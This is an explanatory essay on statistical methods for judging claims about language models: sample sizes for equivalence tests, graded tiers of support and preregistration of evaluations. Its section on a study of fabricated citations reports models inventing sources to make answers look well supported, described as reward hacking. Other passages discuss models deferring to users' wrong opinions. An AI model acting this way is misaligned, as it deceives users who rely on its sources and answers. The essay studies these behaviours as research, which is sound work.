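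Both compression methods adjust the model using a small random sample of text, and the choice of sample adds uncertainty that even a large set of questions doesn't capture. Singh repeated the compression with five such samples for four models and scored the results on two benchmarks. In five of the eight comparisons, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher. This count is a poor measure of how much the sample matters, because if the methods were equally good and chance decided each comparison, the winner would differ among five samples 94% of the time. The scores on MMLU, the larger benchmark, are more informative. The more variable method's scores varied between samples by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error due to the choice of questions. An interval computed from the questions alone applies to one compressed copy of a model and is too narrow for a claim about the compression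 method.

### How many of the sixteen ran enough questions

Since no source had set a margin, Singh applied one of 2 percentage points to all of them, as the audit's own plan specified. For each claim, Singh calculated how many questions an equivalence test would need to have 80% power if the two models were truly equal:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the churn and *m* the margin. At the median churn of 12%, this gives 1,855 questions. Treating the two models' scores as independent, when both models answered the same questions, would raise the figure to 7,722. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many questions as a margin of 2. Difficulty has no direct effect on the requirement. By this formula MMLU needs 2,164 questions, but a harder science benchmark called GPQA needs only 749, because compression causes less churn on it.

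Singh could not assess five of the 16 claims, because the source reported too little or the score had no right and wrong answers. No source reported its churn, so for the other 11 Singh used the median from the most similar published comparisons. Ten of the 11 were tested on enough questions for a 2-point margin. The paper that introduced GPTQ used 1,838 questions, but the formula required 2,010. A slightly lower churn would have reversed this classification, so Singh doesn't conclude that the claim is false, or even that its evaluation was clearly too small.

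Singh reached this count after changing the margin twice. The audit's plan named the 2-point margin and added in brackets "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". Singh first used the 2-point margin, which flagged one claim out of 12, then reread the plan and decided that a source's own margin should take priority. The sources had stated none, so Singh used the largest change in score that each had reported, which raised the number of flagged claims to five. Singh removed one of them because it rested on scores for image captions, to which the formula does not apply. Singh reported the remaining four for ten days, then withdrew that figure and returned to the 2-point margin, which flagged the same claim as at first, now out of 11.

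The error was to treat a source's measured loss, such as 0.15 points, as the largest loss its claim allowed. This also penalised good results, since a claim with a measured loss of 0.15 points would need 178 times as many questions as one held to a margin of 2 points. The plan's condition, "when it states one", should have prevented this, since no source had stated a margin. Singh published the whole sequence of counts, so readers can see how much the number of flagged claims depended on how that condition was read.

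### A mistake in the formula

The formula has another problem, which Singh did not correct. It uses 0.842 for the power, as the researcher's formula did. That value is right for the researcher, because only an estimate that is too low can stop her from supporting her claim. An equivalence test, however, can fail because the estimate is too high or too low. If the two models are truly equal, the formula leaves a 20% chance of each, so the test has 60% power instead of 80%.

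To reach 80%, each kind of failure can happen only 10% of the time, so 1.282 replaces 0.842. Standard formulas split the chance of failure between the two sides in this way, including those used in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool for planning trials, and in the equivalence test in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper. Both the calculator and the paper use an approximation. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives a more exact method that requires numerical integration, but the difference is tiny with thousands of questions.

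The correction multiplies all of Singh's required samples by about 1.39. The overall sample rises from 1,855 questions to about 2,570, MMLU's from 2,164 to about 3,000, and GPQA's from 749 to about 1,040. Singh had found a similar error in the first term, where the project's software used 1.96, the value for a two-sided test. Singh correctly replaced it with 1.645, noting that 1.96 would have inflated every sample by about 27%. But because the second term was too small, even the inflated samples would have fallen short of 80% power.

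The correction still leaves one flagged claim, but it strengthens the evidence against that claim. Singh had recalculated the number of questions needed to test it using the lower quartile of churn in similar comparisons, which gave 1,364, fewer than the 1,838 the GPTQ paper had used. The corrected figure is about 1,890, so the paper's evaluation was slightly too small even at lower-quartile churn. The other ten evaluations are still large enough at their median churn, and would be even with a margin of 1 point.

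The correction also reverses Singh's statement that detecting a 2-point difference takes more questions than ruling one out. At 12% churn, an ordinary two-sided test needs about 2,360 questions to detect a true difference of 2 points with 80% power, while an equivalence test needs 2,570 to show that truly equal models differ by less than 2 points. If the models are not quite equal, the equivalence test needs even more. A compressed model that truly loses half a point is only 1.5 points from the edge of the margin, so certifying it would take about 3,300 questions. Certifying one that truly loses 1 point would take about 7,400.

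## Writing graded categories of support

The researcher's estimate of 6 points was inconclusive about her claim of at least 5. An estimate of 2 points would also have been inconclusive, although it would have suggested a much smaller rise. Graded categories, or tiers, would let her distinguish such results. Suppose she plans three tiers and assigns them by the estimate alone: "refuted" for a rise of less than 2 points, "partly supported" from 2 up to 5, and "supported" for 5 or more. Many readers will remember only the label, so she needs a reason for each boundary.

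### What can justify a boundary

A boundary is easiest to defend if people would act differently on either side of it. Her 5-point boundary meets this standard because a second request costs 1 cent per wrong opinion and each endorsed error costs 20 cents. She needs another action to justify the 2-point boundary. Suppose the company could instead add an instruction to disregard the student's opinion, which costs 0.2 cents per wrong opinion and prevents half of the extra errors. At a rise of 2 points, the instruction prevents one error per 100 wrong opinions, so it saves 20 cents, which is exactly what it costs.

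But the instruction also moves the upper boundary. At a rise of 5 points, the second request only breaks even, while the instruction saves 50 cents per 100 wrong opinions and costs 20 cents. The second request becomes the better choice only above 8 points, so these costs would justify boundaries at 2 and 8, not 2 and 5. Anyone who adds a middle tier for a new action has to recalculate the boundaries on both sides.

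Most established scales base their category boundaries on other grounds. Some use how often a result would occur by chance, and others use how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another.

### Three sigma, five sigma and "suggestive"

Particle physicists express the strength of a result in standard deviations, or sigma. According to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), they conventionally report a three-sigma result as "evidence for" a new phenomenon and require five sigma for a "discovery". Known physics alone would produce a fluctuation of at least three sigma with probability 0.0013, and of at least five sigma with probability 0.0000003. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) adds that journals are very reluctant to use the word "discovery" for weaker results.

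The five-sigma threshold is so strict partly because physicists look in many places. If they search 500 independent places with no real signal, they will find a three-sigma bump about half the time, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 7,000 such searches. They can correct for the number of places searched in one analysis, but Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) write in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that nobody formally corrects for all the analyses at a laboratory, and that five sigma serves as a safety margin for this.

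*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma convention to searches for new particles in the 1960s. One physicist advised then that a bump below about five sigma called only for repeating the experiment, which ties the boundary to an action. The paper also objects to using one threshold for every claim, because more extraordinary claims need stronger evidence. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) lists further reasons for the threshold, including the embarrassment of withdrawing a spectacular discovery, but calls them "not very convincing". It adds that physicists usually rule out a proposed phenomenon at the 5% level, because they consider a mistaken exclusion less serious than a false discovery.

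The researcher planned one comparison, so she has much less need for a safety margin. She would need one if she had tried 500 prompts and reported the best.

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues proposed a similar pair of tiers for other fields in *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018). They wanted to lower the usual threshold for new discoveries from p = 0.05 to 0.005 and call results between the two "suggestive", partly because a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence when measured by a Bayes factor. With 500 questions, estimates between about 3.7 and 5.3 points would be suggestive of some rise. Lakens and many colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that no single threshold suits every study, and that researchers should choose and defend their own before they collect data. Keeping 80% power at the 0.005 threshold takes about 70% more questions than at 0.05, which may be easy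 when testing a cheap model but too expensive when paying human raters.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀).

The odds of H₁ after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely and then learned of a Bayes factor of 10 should put the probability of H₁ at 10/11, or about 91%.

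The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys divided Bayes factors into verbal categories, which *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* (2020) and *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) describe. The statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery proposed different ones in 1995. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, sets these and other scales side by side. The two can describe the same number quite differently:

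| Bayes factor | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | bare mention | bare mention |
| 3 to 10 | substantial | positive |
| 10 to 20 | strong | positive |
| 20 to 32 | strong | strong |
| 32 to 100 | very strong | strong |
| 100 to 150 | decisive | strong |
| over 150 | decisive | very strong |

*Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) says that the people who proposed such scales all chose the boundaries from subjective experience, and it suggests deriving a boundary instead. A piece of evidence changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%, and this effect falls off fastest at 21% and 79%. A Bayes factor of 3.73 raises a probability from 50% to 79%, so the paper treats 3.73 as one unit of evidence. This gives a reason for the size of the unit, but not for how many units a claim should need.

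The Bayes factor also depends on the rival hypothesis. Given the researcher's estimate of 6 points, the Bayes factor for a true rise of exactly 5 points over a rise of zero is about 140, which Jeffreys would call decisive. But the Bayes factor for a rise of 5 points over a rise of 3 is only about 3. The first comparison shows that the user's opinion probably has some effect, while the second is more relevant to whether the effect is large enough to matter.

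Her claim covers every rise of 5 points or more and its negation covers every smaller one, so to calculate a single Bayes factor she would have to decide how much weight to give each possible rise. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem in process tracing, a method for testing explanations of individual cases. In its example, giving equal weight to each version of the rival hypothesis produces a Bayes factor of 20.67, but the worst case for the claim produces only 2.73. The paper's rule requires the first number to be at least 20 and the second to exceed 1, so the example passes. For a reader who finds the worst case plausible, though, the evidence is weak.

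A hypothesis can also have a high Bayes factor and still be improbable. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) objects to Jeffreys's scale with a case in which a closely related ratio is 1,000, well into the decisive range, although the evidence is very weak. Suppose one of a million people committed a crime and a trace from the scene matches a thousand of them, including the suspect. The match has a Bayes factor of about 1,000 for guilt, but the suspect's probability of guilt is only 1 in 1,000. The match is arguably strong evidence, and the probability is low because the suspect was very unlikely to be guilty beforehand. But the match shouldn't be called "decisive", because nobody should decide the case on this evidence.

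### Size and certainty

Sigma levels and p-values combine the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement, so with enough questions even a negligible rise would pass five sigma. A scale based on them should not label any category "strong effect".

Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development, and Evaluations) to report the certainty of evidence separately from the size of an effect. They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists reasons to lower the rating, such as bias in the studies or disagreement between them. Reviewers can also raise it, for instance if the effect is large, so the certainty rating is not fully independent of effect size. They rate the strength of a recommendation in a separate step, so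 good evidence for an effect doesn't commit them to recommending the treatment.

GRADE also considers whether a result is precise enough to be useful. *Proactive therapeutic drug monitoring of biologic drugs* judged this by checking whether the confidence interval included the smallest important effect. The wording of a conclusion can then show how certain it is. *Effectiveness of Anti-Inflammatory Agents to Prevent Atrial Fibrillation After Cardiac Surgery* describes the convention, in which a drug "reduces" deaths if certainty is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate, and "may reduce" them if it is low.

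Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied a similar separation to twelve versions of open language models. Moon prompted each model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. In one test, Moon also supplied the chance that a candidate answer was right, so the model only had to compare two numbers. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The average was 0.037 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.039). The plan called for a "clear no" on whether the effect was large enough to matter if the interval's upper limit was below 0.10. Moon's table therefore reports both a detected effect (p < 0.001) and a "clear no" on its size, whereas a single scale of support would have had to hide one of these answers.

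Moon's other tiers show that a result's category can depend on how the rule treats uncertainty. For every 100 questions the models declined to answer, they gave up about 7 more correct answers than if they had declined the questions whose answers they rated least likely to be right, with an interval from about 1 to 12. This was a "clear yes" under a rule that required only the estimate to be at least 5, but "in between" under a stricter rule, which Moon added before grading the answers, that required the whole interval to be at least 5.

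### How often results land in the wrong tier

The researcher's three tiers use only the estimate, so sampling error can easily put a result in the wrong tier. The table compares them with tiers based on the 90% interval. Under the interval rule, a claim is "supported" if the whole interval lies above 5 points, "partly supported" if it lies entirely above 2 but not entirely above 5, and "refuted" if it lies entirely below 2. Any other result is inconclusive.

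| True rise | Tiers based on | Refuted | Partly supported | Supported | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | estimate | 85% | 14% | 0.4% | – |
| 0 points | interval | 28% | 0.4% | 0% | 72% |
| 2 points | estimate | 50% | 44% | 6% | – |
| 2 points | interval | 5% | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| 5 points | estimate | 6% | 44% | 50% | – |
| 5 points | interval | 0% | 43% | 5% | 52% |
| 8 points | estimate | 0% | 5% | 95% | – |
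| 8 points | interval | 0% | 45% | 49% | 6% |

If she chose the tier by the estimate, she would report at least partial support about 15% of the time even if the user's opinion had no effect. The middle tier is only 3 points wide, and her standard error is 1.9. Even if the true rise were 3.5 points, in the middle of the tier, the estimate would fall outside it 43% of the time. She would need about 2,150 questions to reduce that chance to 10%.

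The interval rule almost eliminates false support, but it exposes a problem with the tiers. Her claim is that the rise is at least 5 points, so a true rise of 3 would make the claim false, yet she would still label it "partly supported" under her plan. Because "refuted" now requires the whole interval to lie below 2, she would refute the claim only 28% of the time if the opinion had no effect, compared with 84% under her earlier rule, which used a cutoff of 5. She would need about 2,800 questions to raise the 28% to 80%.

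She can solve this by treating the middle tier as a second, weaker claim, that the rise is at least 2 points, and giving each claim its own verdict. Her 90% interval ran from 2.9 to 9.1, so her result supports the weaker claim and is inconclusive about the stronger one. Readers learn more from these two verdicts than from "partly supported", and the verdicts are more accurate than the "supported" she would have reported from the estimate alone.

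*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) based its tiers of support on estimates from very small samples. In the study, a model answered questions about 24 research papers either by retrieving relevant passages or by browsing a wiki it had first compiled from the papers. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Cochran predicted that the wiki would score at least 2 points higher on both connecting papers and organising the answer. The prediction would be "weakly supported" if both differences were positive but at least one was below 2, and refuted if either was negative.

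Only four questions counted towards this test. The wiki's advantage in connecting papers was more than 6 points, so its tier was clear. Its advantage in organisation was exactly 2.000, which would have made the prediction "supported". But under the plan's rule for disagreements between the first judge and a second one, their scores were averaged, which reduced the advantage to 1.625 and changed the verdict to "weakly supported". Leaving out one of the four questions would have brought the average back to exactly 2.000.

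The tier for weak support was also easy to reach. If the two systems were equally good, each difference would be positive about half the time. Both would be positive in about a quarter of studies if the two scores were independent, and in up to half if they rose and fell together. Cochran openly discusses how fragile the verdict is and treats the two advantages as separate findings, which is more informative than the combined label.

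### A plan with bins at plus and minus 5 points

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, preregistered more elaborate tiers. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A model might do this by inventing sources that make an answer look well supported. Naboulsi asked twelve open models 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The models came from three families, with four training stages of each, ranging from the base model, which has learned only to predict text, to the finished release. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fake citation.

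In one experiment, a prompt asked for citations. This might increase fabrication merely by producing longer answers, so another prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi compared the two prompts in models trained beyond the base stage, and planned to attribute an increase in fabrication to the request for citations if fabrication was at least 5 percentage points more common with that prompt. A smaller difference in either direction would leave the question unresolved. The plan did not cover the case where fabrication was at least 5 points more common with the long-answer prompt.

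A pilot on one commercial model then suggested a negative difference. Naboulsi drafted a rule for the missing bin that treated a negative difference as evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking, so no result in any of the three bins would have counted against the main thesis. Two reviews of the draft rejected this rule. Under the final rule, a difference of −5 or lower meant that the claim about citation requests had failed, and "unresolved" meant "not supported".

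The pilot data also fell into different bins depending on the estimator. Subtracting the raw fabrication rates gave about −7.0 points, which was a loss. A statistical model that adjusted for question type gave about −2.0 points, which was unresolved. Naboulsi chose the adjusted figure knowing it gave the milder result on the pilot, but before seeing any results for this comparison from the main study. A plan that specified only "the difference in fabrication rates" would have left this choice open until the end.

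Naboulsi added a rule that labels an estimate "boundary-ambiguous" if it is within 2 points of a boundary and its confidence interval crosses that boundary. This is better than ignoring uncertainty, but the 2-point limit weakens it. In the researcher's study, an estimate of 7.5 points would have a 95% interval from about 3.8 to 11.2. The interval crosses the boundary at 5, but the estimate is 2.5 points away, so the rule would classify the result as clear. She could remove the limit and call any result ambiguous if its interval crosses a boundary.

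None of this mattered in the main study, because the difference was +28.35 points, with an interval from 25.58 to 31.12. That figure includes a correction. The original procedure accepted every citation that a program identified as real, but Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were fake. Without the correction, the difference was +12.64 points, with an interval from 10.75 to 14.53. Both figures fall in the same bin, so the correction doesn't change the verdict. But the bin has no upper limit, and its label would not show that the correction more than doubled the estimate.

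Naboulsi's headline hypothesis was that fabrication would rise with each stage of training, and most steeply for questions about real but obscure works, where a model probably can't recall the source and may invent one. A separate check required fabrication on these questions to rise by at least 10 percentage points between the base model and the final stage. It rose from 4.78% to 56.66%, so the check passed. But fabrication also rose on the other questions, and the rise was not significantly steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones (p = 0.12 before correction for multiple tests), so the headline hypothesis failed.

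The 10-point check could not have supported that hypothesis, since it would also pass if fabrication rose equally on every kind of question. To match the claim, the cutoff needed to apply to the difference between the two rises. The failed test was inconclusive because it had only 73% power before correction for multiple tests. After Naboulsi added three models, which raised the power to 83%, the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

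The plan had also named a title for the paper in case of failure, *Citation Fabrication Does Not Cleanly Track Post-Training Stage*. Naboulsi had planned to use it only if the 10-point check failed, but that check passed and the headline hypothesis failed instead. The title would have misled readers, since fabrication rose steeply with training. Naboulsi kept a neutral title and reported the failure in the abstract. A title suited to this failure would have said that the rise was no steeper for obscure works.

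### Faults to look for

Naboulsi's missing bin is a gap, and smaller gaps are easy to overlook. The rule for the wiki, as Cochran's paper summarises it, has no verdict when the difference is exactly zero on one score and positive on the other. This could easily happen with whole-number scores on four questions. The researcher can find gaps by drawing a line from the largest possible fall to the largest possible rise and checking that every point on it has a label. If the rule also uses an interval or a second measure, she has to check every combination.

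Tiers can also overlap, often because they use different units. Suppose a claim counts as supported if the estimate is at least 5 points and as refuted if the difference is not statistically significant. With 200 questions, an estimate of 5.5 points has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 11.3, so the claim counts as both. Even without an overlap, a scale can be useless if its units are wrong. *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* prints Jeffreys's boundaries of 3, 10 and 100 under a heading for base-10 logarithms, which would put the threshold for decisive evidence at a Bayes factor of 10¹⁰⁰.

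Some plans, like Panossian's, have no tier for refutation. Others have a tier for partial support, which is most harmful when every failure is placed in it. Another of Naboulsi's experiments shows how this can happen even with a precise rule. A simple program scored answers on the number and style of their citations, but not on whether the citations were real. It scored the final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. To check whether the program was merely counting citations, Naboulsi compared answers whose counts differed by at most one. The figure fell to 79%, which led to the plan's middle verdict, that counting was now a less likely explanation but still possible. But many of these pairs still compared one citation with none. When Naboulsi later required equal counts, the figure fell to 52%, so counting explained nearly all of the program's preference for the final model.

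A milder label can prevent some of this. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) preregistered a cutoff of 8.25 points for one gain in accuracy, measured 6.4, and reported the result as "UNCLEAR". Readers are less likely to mistake that label for success than "partly supported". The researcher can also apply her rule to simulated data in which the opinion has no effect and count how often she gets each label. If a favourable label appears in 15% of the simulations, she should change the boundaries or ask more questions.

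### Whether to have tiers at all

Some statisticians would drop the categories. McShane, Gal and colleagues argued in *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019) that researchers should treat evidence as continuous and consider it alongside factors such as data quality and the plausibility of the mechanism. Categories exaggerate some differences and hide others. Estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 points would get the labels "partly supported" and "supported", although the evidence is almost the same. Naboulsi's estimates of 12.64 and 28.35 points share a label despite being very different. Reporting the estimate and interval avoids both problems and lets readers with different needs apply their own cutoffs. A hospital that needs a cutoff of 1 point can see that an interval from 2.9 to 9.1 is entirely above it, but couldn't tell that from the label "inconclusive about 5".

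In reply, Ioannidis argued in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses* (2019) that removing the thresholds would give researchers more freedom to interpret results as they liked. Many decisions are also categorical. The company either pays for the second request or doesn't, and somebody has to say beforehand which estimates would justify paying.

The researcher can satisfy both arguments by publishing the estimate, the interval and each question's result, so that readers can apply other cutoffs, along with the verdict that her own cutoff requires. The reply justifies one category for each possible decision, and the company has two, plus a verdict of "inconclusive" for when the data can't settle the choice. That leaves no reason for a category of partial support that nobody would act on.

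## Recording the criteria before the results exist

The researcher now has a cutoff, a test against it and a verdict for every possible result. Readers can argue with these choices, but they need to know that she made them before she saw the model's answers. This is unusually hard to prove in experiments on language models.

### Cheap trials that leave no trace

A psychologist who wants to repeat an experiment with a different questionnaire has to recruit and pay more people, often with an ethics board's approval, which takes weeks and leaves records. The researcher's study takes 1,000 requests, which cost her $5 at half a cent each. For $100 she could run it with 20 different wordings of the user's opinion, and the only record would be her provider's bill. Suppose she wrote new questions for each run and the true rise was just under 5 points every time. Each run would have about a 5% chance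 of supporting her claim, but at least one of the 20 would support it 64% of the time. If some wordings really sway the model more than others, she could find the most persuasive one without relying on luck and present it as typical.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on models are risky because they are cheap to repeat and leave nearly every choice to the researcher. Experiments on people also leave many choices open but are expensive to repeat, while standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to repeat but have fixed questions and scoring. Methodologists call these open choices researcher degrees of freedom, and Vaccaro lists 31 of them in seven groups, from the choice of model to the choice of results to report. Some are familiar from psychology, such as which outliers to drop. Others are specific to models, such as how long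 the model may reason, what information it keeps from earlier trials and when the researcher repeats a failed request.

Even a rule about when to repeat a request can change a verdict. Suppose the model always chooses an answer when the prompt contains only the question, but doesn't choose one in 10% of its replies when the prompt includes a user's opinion. If the researcher repeats those requests until the model chooses, and it then endorses the opinion 30% of the time, the repeats add 3 points to the rise in endorsement. Her paper might describe this only as "we retried incomplete responses".

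Vaccaro used anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, to illustrate the problem. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions given to the model), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the anchoring index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from clearly negative, meaning that the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

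A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring, no anchoring or a reverse effect. She could also report that three different models agreed, since there are 84 ways to choose three models from nine. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. The range of results somewhat exaggerates a researcher's freedom, because each version used only one question and most researchers would average over several.

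### What to register, including the pilots

Researchers using Vaccaro's preregistration template record the model's exact version and settings, the limits on reply length and retries, and every prompt word for word. If another model will score the answers, they also record that model's version and instructions. They state their main outcome, test and decision rule, and how they will handle refused or garbled replies. If they plan to check several models or prompts, they list them all and commit to reporting them all. A later stage may depend on an earlier one if they write the rule beforehand, such as "if accuracy is below 20%, lengthen the context by 500 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

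Researchers who fill in the template are also asked to report how many versions of the prompt they tried in pilots, which models they tried them on and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Someone who tried 15 prompts may have registered the one that gave the expected pattern. Vaccaro warns that this raises the risk of a false positive, but whether it does depends on the claim. If the researcher tests that prompt on new questions, her false positive rate for that wording is still 5%. But her result would be weak evidence about users who phrase their opinions differently, and readers can only recognise this if she reports the other 14 prompts.

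### What each kind of record proves

Many records of a plan rely on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers wrote each plan's hash into the file and had a program recompute it whenever anyone saved a change to the project. This check catches accidental edits, but someone who controls the file can change it and compute a new hash. The researchers also labelled the saved version with a tag in Git, a program for tracking versions. However, Git takes the date of each saved version from the user's computer, and the user can set that date to anything.

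A public commit is better evidence because other people can see or copy it. For *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, a study of models that grade counselling conversations, Han and Kim (2026) committed their plan to a public repository 12 minutes before sending the first of 51,744 requests. Publishing the plan a month earlier would not have been better evidence that it came first, but it would have given people outside the project time to comment on it.

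After data collection began, Han and Kim added one rule, for resending a request after a temporary error at the provider, and it affected one request. They also reported that two of their four hypotheses failed, which suggests that they did not adjust the plan to suit the results. An appendix mentions a pilot in which models accepted certain settings, but the description of the plan doesn't include the pilot's size or whether it used any of the test material. The criteria were set early, but they were not strict. The first hypothesis was that models from different companies would agree less when the grading instructions were in Korean instead of English. Agreement was 0.687 in Korean and 0.745 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Han and Kim counted the hypothesis as supported because the interval for the difference excluded zero.

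An outside timestamp establishes the date more firmly. Panossian sent hashes to a commercial authority, which signed each one together with the time, and to OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger. Neither the researcher nor the service can later change that ledger. However, a timestamp doesn't make the plan public, so someone could timestamp ten plans and publish only the one that worked.

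A registry such as OSF, run by the Center for Open Science, stores a dated copy of the plan. Some registries make it harder to hide plans that failed. OSF eventually makes every registration public, and AsPredicted flags near-duplicates. But nobody is required to check that the plan is complete.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researcher runs the experiment. The reviewers can find a missing verdict or an indefensible cutoff while there is still time to fix it, and the journal has less reason to prefer a positive result. The main drawback is the delay, since a provider may withdraw the model before the review ends.

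| Record | What it proves | What the researcher could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash on her own computer | The plan matches the hash | Rewrite the plan and compute a new hash |
| Public commit | The plan was public when others saw it | Delete or replace it later |
| Outside timestamp | The plan existed by a certain time | Publish only the plans that worked |
| Registry entry | The plan existed by a certain time, and others can find it | Leave important choices open |
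| Registered report | Reviewers also accepted the plan before the planned experiment | Try the experiment before submitting the plan |

PRML is a proposed file format meant to make such records easy to check. Before a run, the researcher writes the metric, the dataset, the threshold and a few other items into a small file called a manifest. A program computes the manifest's hash, which an outside authority can timestamp. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes a tool that later compares the manifest with the results. The tool reports a pass if the result meets the threshold, a fail if it doesn't, and tampering if the registered items have changed. The same page warns that PRML does not require anyone to publish every claim they register.

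The format is also new. In *independent cryptographic review of prml* (2026), the format's only developer seeks money for outside experts to look for flaws, such as a sealed manifest that could later be opened to show different criteria. The format's threshold is a single number, which makes it easy for researchers to compare only the estimate with it. The researcher could instead register the lower end of her 90% interval as the metric and 5 points as the threshold. A fail could then mean either "refuted" or "inconclusive", so she would need a second manifest for the upper end to tell them apart.

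### The run that nobody declared

A timestamp shows that the plan existed by a certain date, but not when the experiment was run. The researcher could run all 1,000 requests on Monday, write a plan to fit the answers on Tuesday, timestamp it, and publish the results on Friday. Even if she proves that the published run took place on Wednesday, a timestamp can't rule out an earlier run on Monday.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how its plan was recorded. The researchers timestamped the plan at 23:05:06 on 25 August 2026, and the program that ran the experiment would not start without a record of it. They also report a pilot of 48 trials that finished 58 seconds before they completed the plan, with only one sentence of documentation changed in between. The timestamp alone would not have revealed this pilot. After the experiment, they placed the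 full package on OSF and stated that this deposit was not a preregistration.

Researchers can also record their runs. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a system for automated research in finance that logs every trial and crash. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so deleting or reordering an entry breaks the chain and stops the project. This prevents researchers from hiding failed trials within the system, but they could still experiment outside it. Panossian acknowledges this limit, claiming only that the "declared run" is tamper-evident.

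Researchers can use the same finance system to register a test on data that do not exist yet. Nobody can have analysed next month's share prices, so a plan registered this month must have been written before the results were known. Most experiments on language models lack this protection because researchers can run the model before they register a plan.

### Registering for the next model

Researchers proposed a way around this in 2026, for studies that use language models to label or generate data. A study following their protocol has four steps:

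1. The researcher develops her prompts and analysis on current models, with as many trials as she likes.
2. She registers the final procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, such as general-purpose models from four named companies.
3. She waits until one of those companies releases an eligible model.
4. She runs the registered procedure on the first such model and reports the result. If the model gives too many unusable answers, she moves on to the next one.

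Her earlier trials can't have included the new model, unless she had access before its release.

The proposers tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, which the proposers treated as all human-written, as written by a human or by AI. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in half of the pairs. The proposers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the later day to have fewer calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

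On the reviews, 17 of 23 successful hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. The proposers also followed their own protocol. Seven combinations had hacked the model before their registration, and six of these failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterwards.

Most of the successful diary hacks were probably flukes. A model that guessed at random would reach the threshold of 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and the models reached it in 44 of the 184 usable cases, or 24%. In 12 of those 44 cases, or 27%, the same combination also succeeded on the next model. Testing the same model again on new diaries might have produced just as many failures.

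The reviews are better evidence, because some hacks there kept working on the next model. Hacks succeeded in 12% of all usable cases, but in 26% of cases where they had worked on the previous model. For example, three successive models reached the 3% threshold when given ten reviews in one prompt. A new model therefore offers some, but not complete, protection against this kind of hack. Using a new model without registering first would offer much less, because four of the six models released after the proposers' registration had at least one combination that worked, and someone free to search could still have found one.

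The protocol has two drawbacks. The smaller one is the wait. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average, with a median of 10.3, which is shorter than most peer review. The larger one is that the test uses a different model from the ones she studied. If newer training has made models less deferential, a claim that was true of every model she piloted may fail on the next one. That result would refute the claim for the new model and leave it open for the old ones. The researcher studying wrong opinions can't wait for another version because a company is waiting to use a particular one, so she has to rely on new questions and an honest account of her pilots.

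### Objections to preregistering

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who questioned registering model experiments on the grounds that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, since others can repeat only the version the researcher chose to publish.

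Horton and colleagues have a point for small studies. A sceptic could test the researcher's claim on 500 new questions for $5, and a successful replication would be better evidence than any timestamp. But someone has to write the questions, and the provider has to keep offering the same version of the model.

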